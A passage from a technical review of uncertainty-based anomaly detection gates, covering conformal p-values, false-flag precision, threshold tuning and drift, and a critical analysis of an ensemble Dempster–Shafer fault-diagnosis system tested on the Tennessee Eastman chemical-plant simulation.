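A hard cap on alerts limits the work, but it can discard the inputs that matter most. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed recorded computer activity in two-hour blocks, with an ensemble of five members and a cap of ten alerts. On one dataset, the cap discarded both signs of an attack because earlier alerts had filled the queue, even though four of the five members agreed on them. A higher cap recovered both signs. They came from the same episode, so the result shows that this failure can happen, but not how often. On another dataset, a cap of ten kept both attacks, but a cap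 of five discarded them.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal p-values put the percentile method on a firmer footing. The engineer sets aside *n* known-class examples, called the calibration set, and computes their uncertainty scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a p-value that, for scores where high means uncertain, is:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one}}{n + 1}$$

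If 3 of 199 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, then *p* = (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02. The gate flags an input if *p* is at most a chosen limit *α*, so it would flag this one at *α* = 0.05 but not at *α* = 0.01.

If the new input belongs to a known class and resembles the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 200. A gate with a limit of 5% flags only inputs in the top ten places, so the chance that it wrongly flags such an input is at most 5%. The extra 1 in the formula counts the new input itself. Without it, an input that scored higher than every calibration example would have a p-value of zero, which a finite sample cannot justify.

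This argument works for any uncertainty score and any classifier, as long as both stay fixed during calibration and use. It also requires exchangeability, which means the order of the calibration examples and the new known-class input carries no information. Randomly sampled photographs from the same source meet this condition, but readings from a sensor that slowly wears out don't.

The same rule can be written as a threshold. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which uses it to detect inputs that attackers have altered, places the threshold at the calibration score with rank

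$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 199 scores and a limit of 5%, this is the 190th. With 19 scores it is the highest, and with fewer than 19 the gate can't flag anything. For the same reason, a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration examples.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer could have drawn. A particular set may give too many false flags for as long as the engineer uses it. With a limit of 5%, the true false-flag rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for sets of 199 scores and about 0.5 for sets of 1,999. Bates and colleagues derive adjusted p-values that hold for most individual calibration sets, for example 90% of them, but using these p-values means detecting fewer anomalies.

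Conformal p-values do not guarantee any detection rate. If the uncertainty score were a random number, a gate with a 5% limit on false alarms would still meet that limit but would catch only about 5% of anomalies. The gate also accepts an aeroplane that every ensemble member confidently labels a dog, because its low uncertainty score gives it a high p-value.

When examples are scarce, setting some aside for calibration can weaken the classifier. Cross-conformal methods divide the data into parts, train a model on all but one part, score the part left out, and repeat until every part has been scored. Garg and Majumder (2025), in *On the Integration of Cross-Conformal Prediction, Ensembles, and Sampling for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine this with an ensemble and note that an ensemble alone gives no guarantee about false flags. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer,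 Kirsch and Preisach, 2026), the guarantees of cross-conformal methods vary and are not equivalent to the exact guarantee that a separate calibration set provides.

### Why rare anomalies produce mostly false flags

A low false-flag rate can still leave reviewers with mostly false flags. Suppose a gate has a detection rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 5%. Among 10,000 inputs, 1% of them anomalies, it flags 80 of the 100 anomalies and 495 of the 9,900 known-class inputs. Flag precision is 80/575, or 14%. The table shows the same gate with different shares of anomalies.

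| Anomalies among 10,000 inputs | True flags | False flags | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | about 500 | 2% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 450 | 64% |

In general, if a share *π* of inputs are anomalies, *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-flag rate:

$$\text{flag precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi) F}$$

When *π* is small, reducing *F* raises precision far more than increasing *D* does. If 1% of inputs are anomalies, increasing the detection rate from 80% to 100% would raise precision only from 14% to 17%. Cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 0.45%, with detection still at 80%, would raise precision to 64%.

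Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). Axelsson's example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector catches all 20, a third of its alarms are false at a false-flag rate of 1 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond.

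An engineer can directly limit the share of flags that are false by using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To keep the expected share at or below *α*, the procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of *m* inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *kα/m*, and flags the first *k* inputs. Bates and colleagues proved that this limit still holds, on average, when all the p-values come from the same calibration set. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a standard anomaly-detection dataset, with 1,000 calibration examples and *α* set to 20%. In that demonstration, 18% of the flags were false and the detection rate was 99%.

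The procedure needs a large calibration set when anomalies are rare. With 10,000 inputs and a limit of 10%, flagging 100 inputs requires the 100th-lowest p-value to be no more than 0.001. With 199 calibration scores, the lowest possible p-value is 0.005, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 500 inputs score higher than every calibration example. That is very unlikely if only 100 inputs are anomalies. With 1,999 calibration scores, 50 such inputs would be enough.

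### Tuning on stand-in anomalies

Controlling the detection rate requires examples of anomalies. An engineer who has 199 of them can apply the conformal argument to anomalies instead of normal inputs. If the threshold is just below the tenth-lowest anomaly score, a new anomaly of the same kind goes undetected with a probability of at most 10/200, or 5%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) limits the share of fires that a camera-based alarm misses, which is feasible because engineers can collect images of fire in advance.

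An engineer tuning a gate to catch unknown classes can only use stand-ins for them, such as images from another dataset. A threshold that suits the stand-ins may not suit the real anomalies. If the cat-or-dog gate is tuned on photographs of lorries, which leave the members undecided, the best threshold may be high, because few cats and dogs produce that much uncertainty. A fox resembles a dog closely enough to score lower, so the gate would accept it. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that existing detectors' performance can vary considerably with the choice of stand-in dataset, and proposed a way to tune them using only the classifier's own training data.

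Published results can hide this problem when the stand-ins come from the same classes as the test anomalies. Zhao and colleagues treated half of the classes in each of three datasets as unknown, then put a fifth of the examples from those classes into the validation data and the rest into the test data. They tuned the threshold and other settings on the validation data. The thresholds were 13.0, 4.5 and 9.9, so a value tuned on one dataset would have been badly wrong on another. In practice, an engineer would not have examples of the unknown classes to tune on. A fairer test would tune on one group of excluded classes and measure detection on a different group.

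### Per-class and double thresholds

A single threshold can flag some known classes more often than others. If images of cats usually get higher uncertainty scores than images of dogs, a gate with an overall false-flag rate of 5% might flag 9% of cats and 1% of dogs. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a single threshold relies on the confidence score being equally accurate for all inputs, and that several thresholds may work better when it isn't.

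To set per-class thresholds, the engineer groups the calibration examples by predicted class and takes a percentile within each group. The groups use the predicted class because the true class is unknown when the threshold is applied. The disadvantage is that each group needs enough examples. At 199 calibration scores per class, ten classes require 1,990, and a rare class may never reach 199.

Chow's rule can also benefit from separate thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a threshold for each class instead. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) gives a method for learning such thresholds from data without having to specify a penalty for rejection.

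McIntosh and Albu (2026), in *BAAF*, looked for defects in images of manufactured goods and found that the right threshold varied too much between types of product for any fixed value to work well. They set it automatically by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped curves to the scores. Some defective pills still scored well within the range of good ones, so no threshold could completely separate the two.

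Double thresholds are useful when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a patient is ill, and we assign a penalty of 5 to wrongly saying "healthy", 1 to wrongly saying "ill", and 0.2 to a doctor's review. "Healthy" has a lower expected penalty than a review when 5 times the probability of illness is below 0.2, which means a probability below 4%. "Ill" has a lower expected penalty than a review when the probability is above 80%. The doctor reviews everyone in between. If the penalties are unknown, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) chooses the two cut-offs by limiting two separate rejection rates.

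An engineer can also put two thresholds on one uncertainty score. The gate accepts inputs below the lower threshold, labels those above the upper one "anomaly", and sends those in between to a reviewer. In the earlier invented test set of 1,000 inputs, 85% of the inputs in the high band were anomalies, compared with 45% in the medium band. Sending the medium band to a reviewer would keep the anomaly label fairly reliable without accepting the 30 anomalies in that band. A system for diagnosing faults in a simulated chemical plant also uses a two-threshold rule.

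### When the data drift

A fixed threshold can become wrong when the inputs change. If a camera's lens gets dirty, the members may become less certain about every cat and dog, and a gate set to flag 5% of them may flag 15%. If new known-class inputs are easier than the calibration examples, the gate may flag fewer than 5%.

When only the mix of known-class inputs has changed, reweighting the calibration examples can correct the p-values. Suppose night-time photographs made up 10% of the calibration set but now make up 40% of known-class inputs. Each night-time example gets a weight of 4 (40/10) and each daytime one a weight of 0.67 (60/90), and the engineer computes the p-value by adding up weights instead of counting examples. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that the exact guarantee no longer holds when the engineer has to estimate the weights. Reweighting also can't help if the calibration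 set contains no night-time photographs.

A running test can show that the calibration set no longer fits. One version described by Hennhöfer and colleagues starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

after each input. A p-value of 0.5 shrinks the total by a factor of 0.71, while a p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 3.5, so four of the latter in a row take it from 1 to 156. If nothing has changed and the p-values behave like independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the probability that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. P-values from one fixed calibration set don't fully meet this condition, so the 1% is only approximate for them.

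Such an alarm doesn't show what caused it. In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues, a rising share of anomalies set it off, but drift in the known classes can also produce a run of low p-values. Drift calls for a higher threshold, but if anomalies are the cause, raising the threshold would let more of them through.

Balachandran proved that no method can always distinguish the two causes without labels. Suppose 5% of inputs are anomalies, and their scores look exactly like those of the most uncertain 10% of known-class inputs. This high-scoring group then makes up 5% + (95% × 10%) = 14.5% of all inputs. Drift in the known classes could produce exactly the same scores with no anomalies present. A method that keeps false flags to 10% in that case can flag only 10% of all inputs, so when the anomalies are real it catches at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of them. For a share of anomalies *π* and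 a limit *α*, the highest detection rate that any such method can guarantee is:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

Balachandran's method resets the threshold using recent unlabelled inputs, after allowing for an estimated share of anomalies. With a limit of 10%, its false-flag rate averaged 4.2% in tests with drift. Its typical detection rate was about two-thirds that of a threshold set with full knowledge of the labels.

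A detector can perform much worse if it learns from its own flags. Balachandran tested one that added the most unusual-looking inputs to a store of anomaly examples, then used the store to score later inputs. When anomalies were rare and arrived in bursts, the detector kept adding known-class inputs during the quiet periods, until they made up more than 90% of the store. Its AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than that of the same detector without updates.

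Labels from reviewers avoid this ambiguity. In Yamada and colleagues' method, a person labels every flagged input and a random sample of the accepted ones. If the sample covers 10% of accepted inputs, each anomaly found in it counts as ten when estimating how many the gate misses. The method adds a margin for sampling error and chooses the threshold that accepts the most known-class inputs while keeping the share of missed anomalies below a limit, such as 5%. The gate starts by flagging everything and accepts more inputs as labels accumulate. If the kinds of anomaly change, the share missed can exceed the limit until reviewers have labelled enough of the new ones.

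## A complete system for diagnosing faults in a simulated chemical plant

Arévalo, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) describe a complete uncertainty-gated system for diagnosing industrial faults in *Anomaly Detection using Ensemble Classification and Evidence Theory*. They tested it on the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer simulation of a chemical plant that engineers have used as a benchmark since 1993. The journal version appeared in *IEEE Access* in 2023.

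One of their ensembles had an average detection rate of 88%, higher than that of any of the five methods they compared it with. But its F1 on anomalies was only 0.40, which suggests that most of its flags were false.

### Turning predictions into evidence

The system's uncertainty score comes from evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory. The theory divides one unit of belief, called mass, among the known classes and an "unsure" remainder. Arthur Dempster introduced the theory in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed it in the 1970s, according to Chen's *Dempster-Shafer for Anomaly Detection* (2008).

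The size of the remainder depends on how reliable the classifier has been. Arévalo and colleagues first measure each classifier's F1 on each class, using held-out data, and treat the result as a confidence weight. If the classifier gives class *k* the probability $p_k$ and its weight for that class is $w_k$, the masses are:

$$m_k = p_k w_k, \qquad m_{unsure} = 1 - \sum_{k} p_k w_k$$

Suppose a classifier gives fault 1 a probability of 94.7% and fault 2 a probability of 5.3%, and its weight for both is 0.95. Its masses are then about 0.90 for fault 1, 0.05 for fault 2 and 0.05 for "unsure".

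Some classifiers output a label without probabilities. For these, the system gives the label a value just below one and splits the remainder among the other classes before applying the weights. It avoids exact zeros because the next step multiplies masses together, and a zero from one classifier could cancel the evidence from another.

"Unsure" means that any of the known classes could be correct, not that none of them is, so the system has to infer a new class from contradictions among its members.

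### Dempster's rule and Yager's rule

To combine two classifiers, the system multiplies each mass from the first by each mass from the second. If both masses support the same class, or one supports a class and the other is "unsure", the product counts towards that class. If they support different classes, it counts as conflict. The total conflict is:

$$c = \sum_{i \neq j} m_1(i)\, m_2(j)$$

where *i* and *j* are known classes. Suppose the first classifier has the masses above and the second has 0.05 for fault 1, 0.90 for fault 2 and 0.05 for "unsure". The conflict is (0.90 × 0.90) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.8125. If the second classifier had the same masses as the first, the conflict would be (0.90 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 0.90) = 0.09.

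Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining masses by 1 − *c* so that they add up to one again. Yager's rule, from 1987, adds the conflict to "unsure". The table lists the resulting masses in the order fault 1, fault 2, unsure.

| Second classifier | Conflict | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the first | 0.8125 | 0.493, 0.493, 0.013 | 0.093, 0.093, 0.815 |
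| Same masses as the first | 0.09 | 0.989, 0.008, 0.003 | 0.900, 0.008, 0.093 |

When the classifiers contradict each other, Dempster's rule splits the mass evenly between their answers and leaves almost none for "unsure", while Yager's rule assigns most of the mass to "unsure". Arévalo and colleagues use Dempster's rule to choose the label and both rules to measure uncertainty.

### A gate with two uncertainty scores

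The system labels an input an anomaly only if its uncertainty under Dempster's rule exceeds one threshold and its uncertainty under Yager's rule exceeds another. The algorithm also includes a lower pair of thresholds, but these have no effect on the output because any input not labeled an anomaly gets a known-class label, whether or not it falls below both of them.

Arévalo and colleagues require two scores to be high before the system raises a flag, but they define both scores as the conflict *c*. With two classifiers the scores are identical, so only the higher threshold matters and the other adds no protection against false flags. With three or more, the scores can differ because the system adds classifiers one at a time, and each rule passes a different intermediate result to the next step.

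The algorithm keeps only the conflict from the last step, so the scores depend on the order of the classifiers. Suppose classifiers A and C both have the masses 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, while B has 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. In the order A, B, C, the final conflict is 0.47 under Dempster's rule and 0.09 under Yager's. In the order A, C, B, the values are 0.89 and 0.81. If both thresholds were 0.5, the gate would accept the input in the first order and flag it in the second, even though each classifier's prediction is the same in both.

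*Information Fusion for Assistance Systems in Production Assessment* (Arévalo, Piolo and colleagues, 2023), the same group's follow-up on retraining, defines uncertainty less clearly. It describes uncertainty both as conflict and as the mass left on "unsure", which can be very different. For the contradictory pair in the table, the conflict is 0.8125, but Dempster's rule leaves only 0.013 on "unsure".

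Unlike mutual information, conflict also responds to ambiguity. Two members that each give 0.475 to each of the two faults and 0.05 to "unsure" have a conflict of 0.45, although their outputs are identical and their mutual information would be zero. Two members with all their mass on "unsure" have no conflict, so the gate would accept the input even though neither member had any evidence about it. Like mutual information, conflict is low when every member confidently makes the same mistake.

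There is little evidence that combining uncertainty scores helps in fault diagnosis. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) compared several scores for deciding which predictions about machine bearings to reject. Disagreement between the ensemble members' votes was the weakest score, and combining two kinds of uncertainty had no demonstrated advantage over the best conventional score. The test looked at avoiding mistakes on known faults, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for new ones.

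### The Tennessee Eastman test

The simulated plant turns four gaseous ingredients into two liquid products, using a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. Each sample contains 52 values, such as temperatures, pressures and valve positions, and samples are three minutes apart. The dataset covers normal operation and 21 faults. In the test recordings, each fault begins after 160 normal samples and continues for another 800.

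Arévalo and colleagues trained ten classifiers, of which five were neural networks and five were other types, such as a decision tree. There are 1,013 ways to combine two or more of them. The researchers used rules to narrow these to 38 ensembles, favouring members that were accurate, made different mistakes from one another, or were especially good at one class.

In the main anomaly tests, the known classes were normal operation and faults 1, 2, 6 and 12, which are relatively easy to recognise. The researchers then injected the faults one at a time as anomalies. The table shows five of the ensembles. The F1 for known classes is averaged over the five classes, and the F1 for anomalies over all the injected faults.

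| Ensemble | Members | F1, known classes | F1, anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | Decision tree, nearest neighbours, naive Bayes | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| H5-1 | The members of M3, a support vector machine and one neural network | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| H5-2 | Naive Bayes, AdaBoost and three neural networks | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| H9-1 | All the classifiers except one neural network | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| H10-1 | All ten classifiers | 0.97 | 0.62 |

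H5-2 was among the best at detecting anomalies, but it took about eight hours to process the anomaly tests, compared with seven minutes for H5-1.

### Does better classification lead to better detection?

Arévalo and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection depends on classification performance. They compared two ensembles, each trained only on normal operation and one fault. The ensemble trained on fault 1, which is easy to recognise, had an average F1 of 0.62 on anomalies, while the one trained on fault 3, which is very hard to tell from normal operation, had an F1 of 0.20. When an ensemble's members can't distinguish the known classes, their predictions conflict on familiar inputs as well as new ones, so conflict is no longer a useful sign of an anomaly.

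Once the members are reasonably accurate, however, improving them further on the known classes doesn't reliably improve anomaly detection. H5-1 was better than H5-2 at classifying known inputs but much worse at detecting anomalies. Eight of the 38 ensembles had an F1 of 0.97 on the known classes, and their F1 on anomalies ranged from 0.32 to 0.62. Across all 38, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.27.

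H10-1 adds a neural network called vgg to the members of H9-1. Vgg was the least accurate of the five networks, with an F1 of just 0.09 on fault 12, but adding it raised the F1 on anomalies from 0.32 to 0.62 and left the F1 on known classes at 0.97.

The order in which the system combines its members may explain this. In the nine ensembles with the highest F1 on anomalies, vgg is listed last, after another network called cmp. If the system combined the members in that order, the final conflict would mostly measure whether vgg disagreed with the others. The pattern could also come from having both networks in a large enough ensemble, since four smaller ensembles that end with the same pair scored only 0.47 to 0.49. Running the same ensemble in several orders would distinguish between the two explanations.

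Different thresholds could also explain the results. AUROC would show whether H5-2 ranks anomalies better than H5-1, but the preprint reports only results at a fixed threshold.

### Checking the 88% detection rate

M3 is the ensemble with the average detection rate of 88%. If that figure and its F1 of 0.40 both describe the anomaly class, they determine its flag precision:

$$\text{flag precision} = \frac{F_1 \times D}{2D - F_1} = \frac{0.40 \times 0.88}{1.76 - 0.40} \approx 0.26$$

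where *D* is the detection rate. About three out of four flags would be false.

Each test combines 960 samples from normal operation, 960 from each of the four known faults and 960 from the injected fault's recording, for a total of 5,760. Only 800 are true anomalies, because that recording begins with 160 normal samples. M3 would catch about 700 of the anomalies and wrongly flag about 2,000 of the other 4,960 samples, an estimated false-flag rate of about 41%.

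These calculations assume that both measures refer to the anomaly class. The F1 almost certainly does, because Arévalo and colleagues present it as a measure of anomaly detection, and one ensemble trained on normal operation and fault 3 had an average F1 of 0.03. An average that included the known classes would be much higher, since the same classifiers had an F1 of about 0.5 on fault 3.

The detection rate is less clear. Arévalo and colleagues define it as recall and, in the table that reports it, describe the injected faults as "unknown or anomaly data". But the table also includes faults 1, 2, 6 and 12, which M3 had learned in training. M3's average rate is 92% for those four and 87% for the other 17. If the figures count anomaly flags, M3 wrongly flagged familiar faults more often than it correctly flagged new ones.

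The rates for the four trained faults must count something other than anomaly flags, such as correct labels. These faults contribute 3,200 samples to each test, so flagging 92% of them would produce more than 2,900 false flags. Even if M3 never flagged normal operation, its F1 on a typical new fault could then be no higher than about 0.31, but the reported F1 is 0.40.

Every row may instead count any kind of fault alarm, which is a common meaning of "fault detection rate" in process monitoring. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), for example, defines it as how often a method detects a fault when one is present. On that definition, M3 would get credit for labelling a new fault as fault 12, which is the mistake that an anomaly class should prevent. The 88% would then not be a detection rate for anomalies, and the estimated precision of 0.26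 would not follow from it.

Removing the trained faults hardly changes the averages. M3's detection rate falls from 88% to 87%, and H5-2's F1 rises from 0.63 to 0.64. Including them matters mainly because it makes the meaning of the detection rate uncertain. M3's low F1 is a better guide to its performance.

### Faults that look like normal operation

M3's most surprising results are for faults 3, 9 and 15. Fault 3 is a sudden change in the temperature of one of the plant's ingredients, fault 9 is a random variation in the same temperature, and fault 15 is a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling system. M3 had detection rates of 91% to 92% on these faults. The best rates among the five other methods were 35%, 34% and 39%.

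These faults barely affect the measurements, probably because the plant's control system adjusts valves and flows to counteract disturbances and can compensate almost completely for some small faults. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) follows earlier studies in leaving them out because they cause no observable change in the mean or variance of the data.

*Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) adds that the three faults produce very similar, though not identical, responses in noisy measurements. With no noise and a perfect model of the plant, one should be able to tell them apart, so researchers have continued to use them as difficult tests. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) notes that the literature regards faults 3 and 9 as "undetectable", but tests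 new monitoring methods on both.

If samples from fault 3 look almost the same as normal samples, a detector that flags 92% of the fault samples should flag nearly as large a share of the normal ones. Each test contains 1,760 normal samples, including those recorded before the faults begin. Flagging 92% of them would produce about 1,600 false alarms, most of the 2,000 estimated above. The comparison with other methods doesn't include false-alarm rates, so it can't show whether M3 recognised these faults or raised more alarms overall. One of the other methods detected only 2% of faults 3 and 9, but a detector that rarely gives false alarms should do badly on faults that look normal.

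Two other results in the preprint suggest that M3 raised too many alarms. Ensembles trained to distinguish fault 3 from normal operation detected only 49% to 50% of it, so it would be odd if M3 could detect 92% without training on any examples. Naive Bayes, one of M3's three members, had an F1 of zero on normal operation. When the other two correctly labelled a sample as normal, naive Bayes would usually have disagreed, which could have raised the conflict enough to trigger a flag.

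H5-2's F1 of 0.64 on fault 3 is surprisingly high. If the fault were truly indistinguishable from normal operation, the best strategy would be to flag all the samples of both, which would give an F1 of about 0.48 with 800 anomalies and 1,760 normal samples. H5-2 also did slightly worse on fault 7, with an F1 of 0.60, even though that fault is a loss of pressure that is easy to recognise.

H5-2 may have detected a real difference that other methods missed. But the test data contain only one 48-hour recording of each fault, and successive samples from a recording tend to be similar, so H5-2 may instead have responded to something specific to that recording. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) uses the newer version of the benchmark, which has 500 recordings of each of 20 faults. Testing H5-2 on many recordings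 of fault 3 would help show which explanation is right.

### The missing thresholds

The preprint gives neither the values of the two thresholds nor a method for choosing them, so other researchers can't reproduce the flags. It is also unclear whether the thresholds were fixed before the tests or adjusted to improve the results, and whether all 38 ensembles used the same values. Using the same values would work poorly for some ensembles if the typical amount of conflict varies between ensembles, as mutual information does.

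Recordings of fault-free operation are enough to set a reproducible threshold. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) includes a simple method that calculates each sensor's mean and standard deviation from those recordings, then flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean.

*LaplaceDiag* (2026) introduces a more elaborate method that identifies which valve or other actuator has a fault. Its tests on the Tennessee Eastman process used 100 healthy recordings as a reference, 150 to calibrate the alarm and 50 to check it, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. By the end of the recordings, it had identified the correct actuator in 248 of 249 evaluations for fault 7 and in all 249 for fault 14. Each set of 249 came from testing three versions of the model on the same 83 recordings, so the evaluations were not independent.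 Both faults are among the easier ones, and each estimate used more than 19 hours of data.

### A newer system on the same benchmark

More recent work has reported much better results in detecting new faults. Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, simulated the plant in six operating modes, which differ in product mix and production rate. The known classes were normal operation and 12 faults. The unknown fault was fault 6, 12 or 20, and the researchers tested each with six pairs of operating modes.

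Their system uses distance instead of uncertainty to decide which inputs to reject. A neural network converts each stretch of sensor readings into a set of features, and the system groups the training examples of each known class into clusters, one for each operating mode. The system rejects a new input if its features are too far from the nearest cluster of the predicted class. Separate clusters help because the same fault can look quite different in two modes, and a single boundary around both could also enclose unknown faults that fall between them.

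The system detected 98.7% of unknown samples on average and wrongly rejected 1.1% of known ones. A gate based on the maximum softmax probability wrongly rejected 1.8% of known samples but accepted more than half of the unknown ones, as did OpenMax and four other methods. The softmax gate's overall accuracy depended heavily on which fault was unknown. With one pair of modes, it was 92% when the unknown fault was a complete loss of one ingredient (fault 6) and 57% when it was fault 20, whose cause is undisclosed in the benchmark.

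Li, Atoui and Li also tested the methods on a real laboratory rig that controls the temperature of a heating loop. Each test had only two known classes, normal operation and either a blocked pump or a blocked pipe, and the other blockage was the unknown fault. The softmax gate averaged 23% accuracy, while the new system averaged 99.7%. Another method that doesn't rely on softmax probabilities alone reached 99.5%, so the new system's advantage over the best alternative was much smaller on the rig than in the simulation.

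These figures are not directly comparable with those for M3 or H5-2, because Li, Atoui and Li generated their own data, trained on more faults and left out faults 3, 9 and 15. They also compared their system with gates based on a single network, so the results don't show how an ensemble would have performed on the same data.

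## Why high uncertainty and novelty are different things

An uncertainty gate measures how hard it is to choose between the known classes. That choice can look easy for an input from a new class and be hard for an ordinary one. In the open-set tests on the simulated chemical plant, for example, a softmax gate accepted more than half of the samples from unknown faults. A gate detects new classes only when novel inputs also produce high uncertainty, which depends on the known classes, the features the members learn and the kind of anomaly.

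### The best rule when outliers are possible

Chow's rule gives the cheapest decisions if every input belongs to a known class. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule when some inputs are outliers, which come from a different distribution than the training data. They call inputs from the training distribution inliers, and give each kind of mistake a cost:

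- $c_{in}$ is the cost of rejecting an inlier.
- $c_{out}$ is the cost of accepting an outlier.
- $1 - c_{in} - c_{out}$ is the cost of accepting an inlier and giving it the wrong label.

The rule also needs two densities, which describe how common inputs like *x* are among inliers and among outliers. If the outlier density is three times the inlier density, a random outlier is three times as likely as a random inlier to look like *x*.

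Let *p* be the probability of the most probable known class. Rejecting *x* costs $c_{in}$ times the inlier density, because it is a mistake only if *x* is an inlier. Accepting *x* costs $(1 - c_{in} - c_{out})(1 - p)$ times the inlier density, for the risk of a wrong label, plus $c_{out}$ times the outlier density. Comparing the two and dividing by the inlier density gives the rule. Reject *x* when

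$$(1 - c_{in} - c_{out})(1 - p) + c_{out} \times \frac{\text{outlier density}}{\text{inlier density}} > c_{in}$$

The first term on the left is large for ambiguous inputs and the second for novel ones. If inputs like *x* never occur among inliers, the rule always rejects them.

Suppose $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ are both 0.2, which leaves 0.6 as the cost of a wrong label. An input with a top probability of 0.6 has a first term of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. That already exceeds 0.2, so the rule rejects the input even if outliers never look like it. An input with a top probability of 0.99 has a first term of only 0.006, so the rule rejects it only if the density ratio exceeds 0.97. In effect, the rule is a confidence threshold that changes from one input to the next:

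| Outlier density / inlier density | Lowest top probability that the rule accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 93% |
| 0.97 | 99% |
| More than 1 | None |

The values of $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ must also reflect how common outliers are, because each density describes inputs only within its own group. If accepting an outlier does ten times as much harm as rejecting an inlier, but inliers are ten times as common, then the two values should be equal.

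Setting $c_{out}$ to zero removes the second term and leaves Chow's rule. If $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ add up to one, a wrong label carries no penalty, and the rule depends only on the density ratio. A gate that uses only the top probability therefore behaves as if outliers did no harm. When a network gives the aeroplane a 98% probability of being a dog, the optimal rule would reject it at any density ratio above 0.94. The true ratio is surely far higher, since photographs of cats and dogs almost never look like aeroplanes, but the network doesn't output it.

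### Why a fixed confidence threshold can fail completely

A low top probability need not be even a rough sign of a new class. Narasimhan and colleagues prove this for the simple case where the training data cover every class but one.

Suppose the inputs are cats, dogs and foxes, and the training data contain no foxes. A perfectly trained network then reports each known class's share of whatever probability is left after removing foxes:

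$$p_{\text{reported}}(\text{dog}) = \frac{p(\text{dog})}{1 - p(\text{fox})}$$

Suppose also that it is best to reject any input that is more likely than not to be a fox. The table shows two inputs.

| Input | True chance of fox, dog, cat | Reported chance of dog | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 9%, 1% | 90% | Reject |
| B | 10%, 50%, 40% | 56% | Accept |

The network classifies input A as a fox with high confidence and gives nearly all the remaining probability to dog. Input B is probably a cat or a dog, but it is hard to tell which. A gate that rejects inputs with a top probability below 80% accepts A, which it should reject, and rejects B, which it should accept. A threshold below 56% accepts both inputs and one above 90% rejects both, so no fixed threshold gets both right.

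The proof uses an extreme case in which cats and dogs are equally likely for every input, so the network always reports 50%. A gate with a threshold of 50% or less accepts everything, and nearly all those decisions are wrong if each input has a 99% chance of being a fox. A gate with a higher threshold rejects everything, which is wrong just as often if each input has only a 1% chance of being a fox. Moving these chances closer to 100% and 0% brings the share of wrong decisions as close to 100% as one likes.

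This is a worst case. The proof uses a different population for each threshold, chosen to make that threshold fail, and a network that can't tell its own known classes apart. Nobody would deploy such a network. The example with inputs A and B is more realistic, because a useful classifier can produce the outputs described for both. Neither the proof nor the example shows how often real inputs behave this way. Narasimhan and colleagues add that using the largest raw score instead of the largest probability can fail too, because raw scores also contain no information about the outliers.

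### Which label fits, and whether any label does

Li and colleagues make a broader version of this argument. An uncertainty gate uses label uncertainty (which known label is correct) as a substitute for what they call OOD uncertainty (whether the input comes from the training distribution). They argue that a better formula for the score can't fix this.

Treating uncertainty as a sign of novelty causes two kinds of error, and Li and colleagues demonstrate both with networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The first is high uncertainty on inputs from the training distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so more than one label is correct. The networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other ImageNet photographs. When the researchers tried to separate the photographs with several correct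 labels from images of classes outside ImageNet, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

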